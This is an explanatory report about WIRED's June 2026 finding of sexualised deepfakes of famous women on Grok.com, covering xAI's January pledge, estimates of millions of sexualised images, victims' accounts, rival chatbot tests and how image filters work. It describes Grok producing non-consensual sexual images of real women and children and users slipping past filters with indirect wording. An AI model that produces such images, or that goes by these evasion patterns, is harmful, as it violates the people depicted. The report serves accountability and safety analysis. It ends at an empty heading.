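# The June 2026 investigation into sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok

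## Grok's image tool, the January 2026 scandal and xAI's promise

In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including a member of the US Congress, on Grok.com, the website of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. A sexualised deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real, identifiable person in a sexual way. Users had made these with Grok's image tool and shared them through public links. Some looked like animation and others like photographs, and some had appeared on X, Musk's social network, only days earlier, according to *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, International Business Times UK's 12 June account of the findings.

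xAI, the company that develops Grok, had promised in January to stop its tool from making them. The promise came after about two weeks in which Grok posted sexualised pictures on X by the million, many of them altered photographs of women who had never agreed to it. What xAI undertook to do takes some untangling, because Grok reaches the public by three routes, two companies run them, and the restrictions did not arrive everywhere at once.

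### The companies and the three routes

xAI makes Grok, which it released in November 2023. X Corp. runs X. People often say that xAI owns X, but the two are sister companies. The most exact description is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, to which both companies made written submissions. Since 28 March 2025 both have sat under a common parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the direct owner of that parent, and the arrangement beneath it stayed as it was. SpaceX therefore did not own either company when they made the January promise, and owned both by the time WIRED looked.

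The AI company was still called xAI from January to June 2026, but has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk said on 4 October it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". The full corporate names appear in a lawsuit that Oregon filed in November, whose defendants include SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, X Corp. and SpaceX, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The Record (2026), in its news report *State AGs sue SpaceX*, identifies SpaceX Super Intelligence as the former xAI.

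There are three ways to use Grok:

- Grok on X is a chatbot inside the X platform. X Corp. provides it to people with an X account.
- @Grok is an account on X that xAI operates. A user mentions it in a thread, and the answer, with any image, appears in that same thread.
- Standalone Grok is the Grok app and the website Grok.com, which xAI runs separately from X. It has some settings that the other two lack.

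An image that @Grok makes in a public thread is public by default. With Grok on X and Standalone Grok, nobody else sees the image unless the user shares a link to it. Most of what is known about the scandal depends on this difference, because outsiders can collect and count what @Grok posts but see only the Standalone Grok images that users choose to show. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for a breakdown of the harmful deepfakes Grok had made, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one for Standalone Grok.

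### From the first image feature to the "Edit Image" button

Grok began generating images in August 2024, at first only in Grok on X and using another company's model. In December 2024 xAI introduced its own model, Aurora, and offered it on Standalone Grok as well.

@Grok gained the ability to make images from a written request in March 2025. About a month later, users could also ask it to edit existing images. This was arguably a bigger change than any of the new models, because a stranger could now reply to somebody's photograph and have an altered version appear underneath it, in front of the same audience. In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine on all three routes. The main improvement in editing was that it preserved the face from the source picture, which helps people retouch family photographs but also makes the person in a deepfake recognisable.

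Grok.com added a setting called Spicy mode in August 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies how platforms and AI systems behave. The setting permits adult content, including full nudity. On 15 August, a coalition of fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked US authorities to investigate Grok Imagine. The federation recalled that complaint in its *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), noting that the feature at the time belonged to a standalone app that still made it somewhat harder to use real photographs.

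Sexual deepfakes of famous women, like those WIRED found in June, were among the first that Grok produced. According to an expert comment that the University of Oxford (2026) published on 14 January, Grok's video generator produced them as soon as it launched, and sexualised images of ordinary women followed in the months after. It attributes the January scandal to xAI's decision to build Grok from the start with fewer guardrails than other assistants, not to a glitch.

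On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it took users to Grok.com to edit the picture, which they could then download or post on X. The button made it slightly easier to alter a photograph seen on X, but xAI did not release a new model with it.

### Two weeks on X

Requests for @Grok to undress women grew through December, according to AI Forensics. Using AI to remove or replace the clothes of a person in a photograph is called nudification. xAI and X Corp. say they became aware of the problem on 28 December and began to investigate then. The @Grok account posted an apology that day for an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised attire. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that another post under Grok's name a few days later admitted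 "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. Safeguards here means the filters, moderation and account bans that should stop a tool from making or keeping forbidden material.

Grok's account began posting far more images on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a fourteenfold rise.

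For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. About 95 per cent of the mentions were replies to other posts, and in nearly all of those, the person calling on @Grok had not written the original post. Judging by profile pictures, 83 per cent of the people asking for images seemed to be men, but only three in ten of those pictures showed a face, and Bouchaud called the method a first approximation.

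xAI and X Corp. blamed "adversarial users" who, they told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, had slipped past the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. AI Forensics disagreed: users had no need to circumvent anything, because simple and direct requests worked. Some users surely did resort to code words. But AI Forensics had read the requests themselves, which were public, and its account fits the numbers better. It is hard to see how millions of images in nine days could depend on a trick.

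Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 5 January a European Commission spokesman told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal", as Fortune (2026) reported. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January.

### Counting the images

The highest and best-known estimate is that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according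 to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH applied this share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, which gave 3,002,712. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of 23,338 by the same method.

Three million images in eleven days, or 15,840 minutes, is about 190 a minute, the rate that SpaceDaily and many other outlets reported. Images of children averaged one every 41 seconds, the figure in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Both rates are averages over a period that started slowly. If CCDH's total and the Times's total are comparable, only about 200,000 of the images date from 29 and 30 December, so the rate from New Year's Eve onwards was probably nearer 220 a minute.

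The seven-digit total is estimated from a sample, so it is less precise than it looks. Sampling error could shift the three million by around 30,000 either way, which hardly matters. The estimate for images of children rests on just 101 cases, and its plausible range is about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" affects the results far more than sampling error does.

Conger and colleagues estimated that 1.8 million of 4.4 million Grok images were sexualised images of women, a figure they called conservative. They took 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January and ran two AI models over them, one to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether a picture was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. At least 41 percent of the images met both criteria, and they applied that share to the 4.4 million.

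The two estimates differ by 1.2 million, although they cover almost the same images. CCDH also counted men and children. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 per cent of the images with scantily dressed people showed women. If that held for CCDH's sample too, its three million would include about 2.4 million images of women, leaving a gap of about 600,000. The two extra days in CCDH's period explain perhaps 130,000 of that. The rest must come from different definitions, and CCDH's, which counted any swimwear, was evidently looser. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X (a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January), which might raise doubts about its neutrality. The Times's separate count, which was also very large, makes that less of a concern.

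Bouchaud gathered 20,000 images that @Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content, but did not estimate a total. He had a Google model describe each image, then checked 100 by hand. Of all the images, 53 per cent showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud looked through the images of young people himself and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15 per cent of his sample, compared with 0.5 per cent for sexualised images of children in CCDH's. The periods and definitions differ, so the two figures do not contradict each other, but neither is very firm.

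The typical victim on X in January was an ordinary user. Public figures appeared in more than 350 of Bouchaud's images, or 6 per cent, and the most frequent were men such as Donald Trump, Musk and Cristiano Ronaldo. But Conger and colleagues found popular influencers, musicians and actresses among the women in the altered pictures.

None of the three counts measures consent. They would include a picture of an invented woman in a bikini, or one that a user had made of herself. They therefore don't show the amount of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's agreement. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the exact volume. It concluded only that NCII and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had been present, which the companies did not deny.

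The counts also leave out everything that users made in private. AI Forensics looked at about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content it analysed showed nudity or sexual activity, including some deepfakes of politicians. These conversations can't be treated as representative of all private use, because they include only those that outsiders could access. But the material was far more explicit than the bikini pictures on X, and it came from the part of Grok where WIRED found its images in June.

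### What xAI and X promised

The companies announced their restrictions in two steps. By the account that xAI later gave to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the changes were these:

- On 8 January xAI stopped @Grok from answering requests that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, including attempts to get round the block.
- Also on 8 January, xAI and X Corp. limited image generation through @Grok to users who pay for X Premium.
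- On 14 January xAI applied the same block on sexualised deepfakes to Grok on X and to Standalone Grok, for all users, paying or not.

The companies also took measures that had no single date. They searched for forbidden images that Grok had already made, acted against those they found, suspended repeat offenders and reported some to the police. xAI refined its classifiers, the programs that label a request or an image (as sexual, for example) so that the system can block it.

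X's safety team announced the main restrictions in a statement on 14 January. According to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), X said it had taken technical steps to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users including paying subscribers. X would block Grok and X users from creating images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" only in places where this is illegal. The statement also called the limit to paying users an "extra layer of protection" and declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Much of the press treated the restrictions as a general ban, as in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), although the statement's wording was narrower.

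The first step may not have worked as xAI described it. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote on 9 January that paying users could still undress people on command. Verified users had accounted for 22 per cent of image generation before the change and for practically all of it afterwards, and AI Forensics complained that X had turned the restriction into a source of income. Yet the nonprofit's own measurements partly support xAI. The share of @Grok's images with people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to under 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. @Grok's output had clearly changed by the time of the public statement, whether because of the block, the charge or both. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reported that CCDH had found 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample still up on 15 January.

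The second step matters more to the June investigation because it concerns Grok.com, but sources conflict on whether it took effect there. xAI says the block covered Standalone Grok from 14 January. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues wrote that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget also mentioned reports that the standalone app still undressed real people, and AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. Sexual content alone doesn't show whether the block worked, since xAI allows much of it when the adults are fictional. But the reports of real people being undressed suggest that the block was not working properly, though xAI may have switched on something that caught too little. xAI gave the Canadian regulator no figures to show that the block worked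 on Standalone Grok, and the regulator later judged the January response too slow and too weak.

Read strictly, the statement of 14 January promised little about Grok.com beyond the blocks in countries where such images are illegal. The account xAI gave in Canada goes much further, and it is fair to hold the company to its own account. By that account, from 14 January 2026 no user on any of the three routes should have been able to make a sexualised deepfake of an identifiable person. For deepfakes made before that date and still online in June, the relevant commitment is the separate one to search for such images and act on them.

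## How the investigation was done and which women it found

The American technology magazine WIRED ran the investigation. International Business Times UK and outlets in France, Brazil and Russia also reported it, but they drew on WIRED's article and don't seem to have looked for their own material, so their reports aren't independent evidence for its findings.

*Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), published by the French technology site Clubic on 12 June, described the deepfakes as still accessible that week. By then, the block that xAI says it applied to Grok.com was almost five months old.

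### Hundreds of share links

WIRED's reporters opened hundreds of public links to Grok.com and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos. Users had also posted some of the links on X, in some cases only days before.

What a user makes on Standalone Grok stays private until they share it. The site then creates a share link, a web address that opens that one item for anyone who has it. The user might send the link to one friend or post it publicly on X.

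Many users have probably shared Grok content more widely than they meant to. In the summer of 2025, Google was found to be indexing content that people had passed on with Grok's "share" button, even through a messaging app, according to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*, a German news report from early January. By the time of that report, WIRED had found explicit Grok.com videos in Google's results, and their makers apparently thought nobody else could see them. X required people to log in to view certain content, whereas Grok.com seemed to have no access control. AI Forensics similarly complained that chatbots' sharing features can expose a conversation to search engines even if the user never posts it on a social network.

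Neither International Business Times UK nor Social Media Today, a trade news site, explains how the reporters gathered their links in June. They may have searched Google again, followed posts on X or read the forums where people discuss Grok. The method matters because links from a deepfake forum would almost certainly include far more sexual material than links from an ordinary search.

One advantage of share links as evidence is that they lead to pages on Grok.com, xAI's own website, so there is little doubt about who hosted them. A picture on X could have come from any image generator, so its origin can always be disputed.

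### What "dozens" refers to

Several outlets seem to have misread WIRED's count. Social Media Today quotes WIRED as reporting that dozens of links led to sexualised images and videos, "including those created without the subject's consent". So some of these items were non-consensual, but possibly not all. International Business Times UK reported dozens of non-consensual images and videos, and Clubic reported dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

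WIRED also found fully explicit Grok Imagine videos of women who appeared to be invented. If the dozens include those videos, as the wording suggests, the number of sexualised deepfakes of real women is smaller than the headline figure, though it is unclear by how much. International Business Times UK mentions "multiple high-profile women", so there were at least several.

People sometimes attach a much larger number to the investigation, 15,000 image links gathered in two hours. Those links date from 31 December 2025, the day the flood of images on X began, and not all of them led to sexualised images. The figure makes sense as a partial collection of everything Grok was posting at the time, since the count by The New York Times (2026) averages about 40,000 images every two hours. Neither figure covers Grok.com in June.

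### The women

The only politician the reports name is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic US representative from New York. Her spokespeople did not immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment.

Accounts of the material showing Ocasio-Cortez are not entirely consistent. Salvatico (2026), in *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos*, an article for the Brazilian site Canaltech, wrote that dozens of items contained simulated nudity of celebrities and of Ocasio-Cortez. International Business Times UK, in a fuller account, names her just before describing videos of partly clothed women. It is safer to say only that she appeared in sexualised material.

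The reports do not name the others, who were celebrities. The lists of names in circulation come from other sources. For example, Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual Abuse* names ten women, including former US Vice President Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, but its list comes from CCDH's January study of images on X. Images of some of the same women may also have been on Grok.com in June, but the list does not show this.

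Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, was also among the women. WIRED found her, unlike the others, on X, where a user had posted a Grok Imagine video that altered her likeness to show her dancing in a bikini. St. Clair had been suing xAI since January over earlier deepfakes. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, described the new material as "ridiculing the mother of Musk's child".

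The video of St. Clair is the June finding that most closely matches the wording of X's 14 January statement, which mentioned bikinis. It is unclear whether the video broke the exact terms of that statement, because X's worldwide restriction applied to "the Grok account" and the reports don't establish whether the user made the video through that account, elsewhere on X or on Grok.com. xAI later told the Canadian privacy regulator that the block covered all three routes, which would mean it applied whichever one the user took.

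### Realistic or animated, nude or clothed, real or invented

Some of the material was plainly synthetic or looked like animation, while other items were photorealistic. Some items showed full nudity or sexual acts, and others showed partly clothed women in scenes of captivity. Some of the women were real, but others seem to have been invented.

Whether an item is a sexualised deepfake depends on two of these differences:

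| What the item showed | Sexualised deepfake? |
| --- | --- |
| A recognisable real woman, nude or in a sexual act | Yes |
| A recognisable real woman, partly clothed, as a giant man's captive | Yes, because the scene is sexual |
| St. Clair dancing in a bikini | Yes |
| An invented woman, nude or in a sexual act | No |

Visual style does not affect the answer, since a cartoon can also show a recognisable person, but it does affect the risk. Antipov (2026), in *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, pointed out that a photorealistic picture can make someone look like a participant in a real event. A cartoon is unlikely to mislead people in this way.

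The invented women are a separate matter, because an explicit video of an imaginary adult does not in itself break the January pledge.

In the captivity scenes, a giant man holds a partly clothed woman in his fist, which is not what most people mean by a deepfake nude. Clubic described some of the material on Grok Imagine as staged coercion. That seems right, because the scene is made for viewers to enjoy watching a half-undressed woman who cannot get away. It would have the same purpose if she wore somewhat more clothing.

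Viewers won't mistake a video of a giant picking up a member of Congress for a real recording, but the January cases suggest that a deepfake can do harm even when nobody believes it. Women whom Grok undressed in public threads on X were distressed even though anyone could see the request to Grok just above the picture. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took a similar view in law, finding that a deepfake of an identifiable person is that person's personal information even if what it shows is inaccurate. Public figures have always had to put up with grotesque caricature, but the comparison is weak when the image makes no point about anything the woman has said or done.

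Rules often set a different threshold. xAI's acceptable use policy forbids "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner", and it is arguable whether a depiction of a partly clothed captive is pornographic. AI Forensics objected in January that laws tend to concentrate on "sexually explicit" content, although bikini pictures, or an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, also harm women. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, doubted that bikini pictures would qualify for removal under a US law that gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate deepfakes after a complaint. The undertaking that xAI described to the Canadian regulator was broader, covering "sexualized deepfakes of identifiable individuals", which on any natural reading includes the captivity videos.

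Scenes like these are probably harder for a classifier to catch than plain nudity, because they show less bare skin and the classifier has to rely more on what is happening. That is only a partial defence of xAI, because most of the rival chatbots WIRED tried refused the same kind of request.

### Harm to the women depicted

The reports on WIRED's investigation contain no testimony from the women in the June material. Most of what we know about the effects of such deepfakes comes from women whom Grok users targeted during the winter.

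St. Clair is in both groups. In January she told Fortune (2026) that users were turning pictures from her X profile into sexualised images, including some that she said depicted her as a minor. Her toddler's backpack was visible in the background of one picture. "I felt so disgusted and violated," she said.

Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, gave a more detailed account in AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026). In December she noticed that people were using Grok to alter a few photographs of her in gym clothes and a bikini. The first changes were mild, such as different hair or make-up, but they soon became sexual. Because @Grok posts its pictures automatically, she came across many of them in the comments on her own page. "Someone has hijacked your digital body," she said. She described wanting to hide herself, and said her fear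 later turned to rage. Grok refused the worst request she knew of, but it produced pictures of her in a bikini or lingerie, which she called an assault.

An online creator made nearly the same comparison. She told The Cut that being a target felt like a "digital version" of a "sexual assault", and that it was uncomfortable to have someone assert that power over her, according to *Live Coverage*, a running timeline for Futurism (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The timeline also shows that scenes of captivity predated June, as users in January were already making Grok place real women in scenes of humiliation, injury and kidnapping.

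The accounts of three women who chose to speak to journalists can't show how common or lasting such reactions are. But all three describe losing control over their own bodies, and the image didn't have to be fully nude or fool anyone for them to feel this, which matters for the June material.

The Canadian regulator looked at harm more broadly and concluded that making and publishing sexualised deepfakes creates a real risk of significant harm, including damage to reputation, psychological injury, lost job opportunities and sextortion (blackmail using sexual images). This was a legal assessment of risk. The regulator did not survey victims, so it did not measure how often these harms occur.

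Deepfakes may do further harm to women in politics. Omny Miranda Martone, founder of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an American advocacy group, said in the Truthdig article that people use deepfakes to silence public figures, particularly women of colour in politics, and gave Ocasio-Cortez as a prominent example. The June links do not show why anyone made the deepfakes, so they can't confirm that motive. Still, a politician can't easily withdraw from public view, as Dixon at first wanted to do.

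How an image spreads also changes the harm. Bouchaud told AFP that @Grok's public posting carried a higher risk of direct harassment than private nudification apps do. The risk from a share link falls somewhere in between. The woman gets no notification and may never learn that the page exists, which spares her what Dixon went through in her own comments, at least until somebody posts the link on X. But she also can't ask a company to remove a page she doesn't know about. Indicator criticised the American removal rule for relying on victims to find and report the images.

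### What can be concluded from the links

The June findings show that sexualised deepfakes of real women were on xAI's own website five months after the January pledge. WIRED didn't need a representative sample to establish this. If xAI's position is that its safeguards stop such material, a few examples are enough to prove that they don't always work, however the reporters found them. The pages also went offline after WIRED asked about them, which would be odd if WIRED had misdescribed their contents.

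We cannot tell from the findings how common the material was. Even the share of opened links that were sexualised is uncertain, because "hundreds" and "dozens" are imprecise. It could be under 3 per cent, if the reporters opened 900 links and 24 were sexualised, or nearly half, if they opened 200 and 96 were.

Exact numbers would still not be enough to estimate what share of Grok's output is sexualised deepfakes, because the links reporters review are not a random sample of everything Grok has made. They include only what users chose to share and the reporters then managed to find. If, to invent an example, 40 of 400 reviewed links led to sexualised deepfakes, the rate would be 10 per cent for those links, but it could be higher or lower for Grok's output as a whole.

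The first of those filters alone can change the answer completely. If 10,000 of a million Grok images were sexualised deepfakes, they would make up 1 per cent of its output. If users then shared 11 per cent of the deepfakes and 1 per cent of everything else, there would be 1,100 links to deepfakes and 9,900 to other images, so deepfakes would make up 10 per cent of the links. But if users were wary of being caught and shared deepfakes only a ninth as often as other images, the same 10 per cent of links would mean that half of Grok's output was sexualised deepfakes. Neither scenario is especially likely, but the links alone cannot rule out either.

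The January studies could estimate rates because @Grok posts in public, which let researchers collect its images without choosing them by content. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. Harrison Dupré's timeline takes this figure from Bloomberg. Heise online put the rate at almost 100 times the output of five other deepfake platforms combined. Nobody outside xAI could do the same for Grok.com, and xAI said it couldn't either.

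The other big gap in the evidence is dates, because Grok.com does not show when a user made an item. Grok Imagine arrived in July 2025, so an undated item could come from any point in the eleven months before WIRED looked, and roughly half of that period falls before the restrictions of 14 January. A subheading in Antipov's article refers to dozens of "new violations" in just a couple of days, which goes well beyond the evidence. The posts on X help a little, because an item linked there in early June must have existed by then. People probably tend to post things soon after making them, but a user could also have posted an old video.

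For many of the items, we can't tell which part of xAI's response failed. If a user made a deepfake after 14 January, the block on creating it did not work. If it was older, the block may have worked, but xAI's searches for forbidden material had missed it for five months. Social Media Today treated the findings as proof that Grok was "still generating" deepfake nudes. That may well be true, but an undated hosted page does not prove it. xAI presumably has records of the creation dates and could settle the question.

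The findings are also compatible with a large improvement since January. Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought newer filters had reduced the nudification of real people, and such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. They had no reason to make xAI look good, so their complaints are decent evidence that something had changed. The dozens of bad links could be the remainder of a much bigger problem, or a small part of one that had mostly moved to less visible places.

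The focus on famous women is partly a result of the method. Reporters can recognise a film star or a member of Congress, but they have no way of knowing that a private person in a video exists, and might well assume she is invented. Some of the apparently synthetic women in WIRED's material could therefore have been real.

Research on another site suggests how many women such a search might miss. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined AI-made explicit images on the message board 4chan. The researchers used classifiers to find sexually explicit pictures, then to detect those that AI had generated entirely or had altered to undress someone. They sorted the people in these images into celebrities and others. Non-celebrities made up 55.78 per cent of the targets, and 60.26 per cent of those in videos. The researchers argue that earlier work overlooked them because there are so many different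 targets, the images of each one do not spread far, and the public pays little attention to them. Users of 4chan are not typical of Grok's users, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to Grok. But on X in January, public figures also appeared in only a small minority of the images that Bouchaud collected.

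## The same requests on rival AI systems

WIRED tried requests like those behind the Grok images on four rival chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them as inappropriate, International Business Times UK reported. Google's Gemini rejected one request but eventually answered another with a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Google declined to comment.

Claude's refusal means little here because Claude could not have made a realistic picture of a celebrity anyway. According to Anthropic's help page *Can Claude produce images?*, it does not generate photos or illustrations the way image tools do. The other three rivals have image generators, and one of them complied with the requests.

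The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Grok. WIRED started from images that Grok had already made, so the comparison left out requests that Grok had refused. Some users may have reworded a request a dozen times before Grok accepted it, and wording that gets past Grok's filters would not necessarily get past ChatGPT's. A fairer test would give every system the same new requests many times. The coverage of WIRED's article doesn't mention any attempt to run the requests on Grok.

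### How much a few refusals prove

WIRED seems to have tried only a few requests, and a short run of refusals is weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a system complies with a forbidden request one time in five. The chance that it refuses three in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so a reporter who stopped after three attempts would more likely than not see no problem at all. It takes 14 straight refusals to push that chance below 5 per cent. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a hundred with the same confidence takes 299. (All of this assumes that each attempt is independent of the others.)

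The Gemini result implies at least two requests. If ChatGPT and Meta AI each received the same two and complied half the time, the chance of both refusing every request would be only about 6 per cent. If they complied one time in five, it would be 41 per cent. So these two rivals probably don't comply freely, but the test can't distinguish a fairly good filter from an excellent one. The Gemini result is firmer, because a single image is enough to show that Gemini could produce one.

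Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert who has tracked explicit synthetic material for nearly a decade, told WIRED that Grok and X might have made some changes since January but had still not reached "the standard of the other mainstream tools that are available". He had been slightly harsher in January, when xAI had just limited image generation on X to paying users. He told Fortune (2026) then that the paywall put no "meaningful limitations" on the model itself. He also doubted that payment details would help to identify offenders, because people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. His judgement rests on much more than WIRED's few requests, so it is better evidence than the test alone, although Gemini's lapse suggests that the mainstream standard is uneven.

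In October, Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan ran a small test on four assistants, including Grok. Bhuiyan gave them an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). Bhuiyan also asked for a woman's dress to be removed.

| System | WIRED, June 2026 | The Guardian, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Blocked the requests | Removed the hijab, refused to remove a dress |
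| Meta AI | Blocked the requests | Not in the test |
| Claude | Blocked the requests, but does not make photographs | Declined to remove the hijab |
| Gemini | Refused one, produced an image for another | Refused to remove the hijab, then complied after a change of wording |
| Grok | Had made the images that prompted the test | Removed the hijab, refused to remove a dress |

Grok and ChatGPT both refused the plainest kind of nudification request, which fits what researchers told WIRED about better filters since January. But after refusing, Grok offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might be replaced with underwear. X had named underwear in its January statement about real people. The woman in the picture did not exist, so the offer broke no promise, but it is odd if Grok's maker wants it to stay well clear of nudification.

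### How an image tool blocks a request

A company starts with a written policy on what users may not make. The policy gives the company grounds to suspend an account, but stopping an image takes software. OpenAI has described its own software in unusual detail.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) describes the sequence of checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0, which the company released two months before WIRED's article. A classifier first screens the request and can block it before any image is generated. If the request passes, a second AI model checks everything that goes into the image generator, including any photograph the user has uploaded, and then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. For the next version, OpenAI added a check that considers the photograph and the words together. This matters for deepfakes because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding instruction can together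 produce a harmful edit.

OpenAI tested the system on 3,112 images made from requests it had designed to break its rules on sex, violence and other subjects. An AI grader judged that 685 of the images broke those rules. The check on the request caught 77.2 per cent of the 685, and the check on the finished image caught 87.3 per cent. Together they caught 96.1 per cent, leaving 27 images that a user would have seen.

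Two checks are clearly better than one, though they miss some of the same images. If their failures were independent, both checks should have missed only about 20 images. They missed 27, which suggests that an image missed by one check is somewhat more likely to be missed by the other.

OpenAI also trained the image generator's "thinking" mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. In that mode, 6.7 per cent of the images broke the rules, compared with 22 per cent in the standard mode. The two checks then caught a smaller share of the bad images than in the standard mode, 87.5 per cent, perhaps because the generator had already avoided making the obvious ones. In both modes, just under 1 per cent of hostile requests produced a forbidden image that got past the checks.

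OpenAI seems to rely far more on filters to stop sexual images than to stop other harmful ones. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that about 77 per cent of all hostile requests to the main model ended in a harmless picture, but only 10.4 per cent of sexual requests did. The filters blocked another 89.1 per cent of sexual requests, and 0.52 per cent got through, compared with 2.07 per cent for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two failure rates, which fit one failure and four failures in a set of 193 requests.

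OpenAI also lets users of its video tool Sora upload pictures of real people only after they attest that those people have consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. Users can lie because the requirement doesn't verify consent, but it probably deters some casual misuse and makes it harder to plead ignorance later.

### Why indirect wording gets through

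The simplest filter checks a request against a list of forbidden words. It fails whenever a user describes a sexual scene without using any of them, because it doesn't assess what the words mean together.

The image generator itself can usually interpret indirect wording that a filter misses. *CGCE* (2025), a paper on stopping image models from depicting unwanted subjects, explains that the part of a modern generator that processes the request spreads meaning across the entire sentence. A harmful idea can therefore be expressed in words that all look safe, and a method that measures how close each word is to a forbidden topic will miss it. The paper's remedy is a classifier trained on whole requests.

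Trained classifiers learn from large collections of known examples and often do badly on risky content unlike those examples, according to *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of image generators. Newer filters use general AI models that can apply a written policy to a picture without extra training. These filters adapt more easily when the rules change, but someone has to write the policy very carefully.

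xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filtered both requests and outputs, in part with classifiers that check for specific key words. It also used lists of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Such lists catch copies of old images, so they are little help against a picture that Grok has only just made.

International Business Times UK reported that the users whose material WIRED found had often avoided explicit terms and described what they wanted indirectly. This suggests that explicit terms no longer worked reliably, which would be an improvement on January. xAI also told the Canadian regulator that it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing. But a user can ask for a new scene with a celebrity in it without mentioning removing clothes, so this improvement would not necessarily have stopped the captivity videos.

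A filter that took a request's context into account might have done so. xAI was still developing and testing one when the regulator published its findings on 11 June. In April, OpenAI had described a model trained to reason about its content policies, as part of a product already on release. The difference between the two companies at that point was therefore partly technical, and xAI knew it lacked such a filter.

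### What xAI allows

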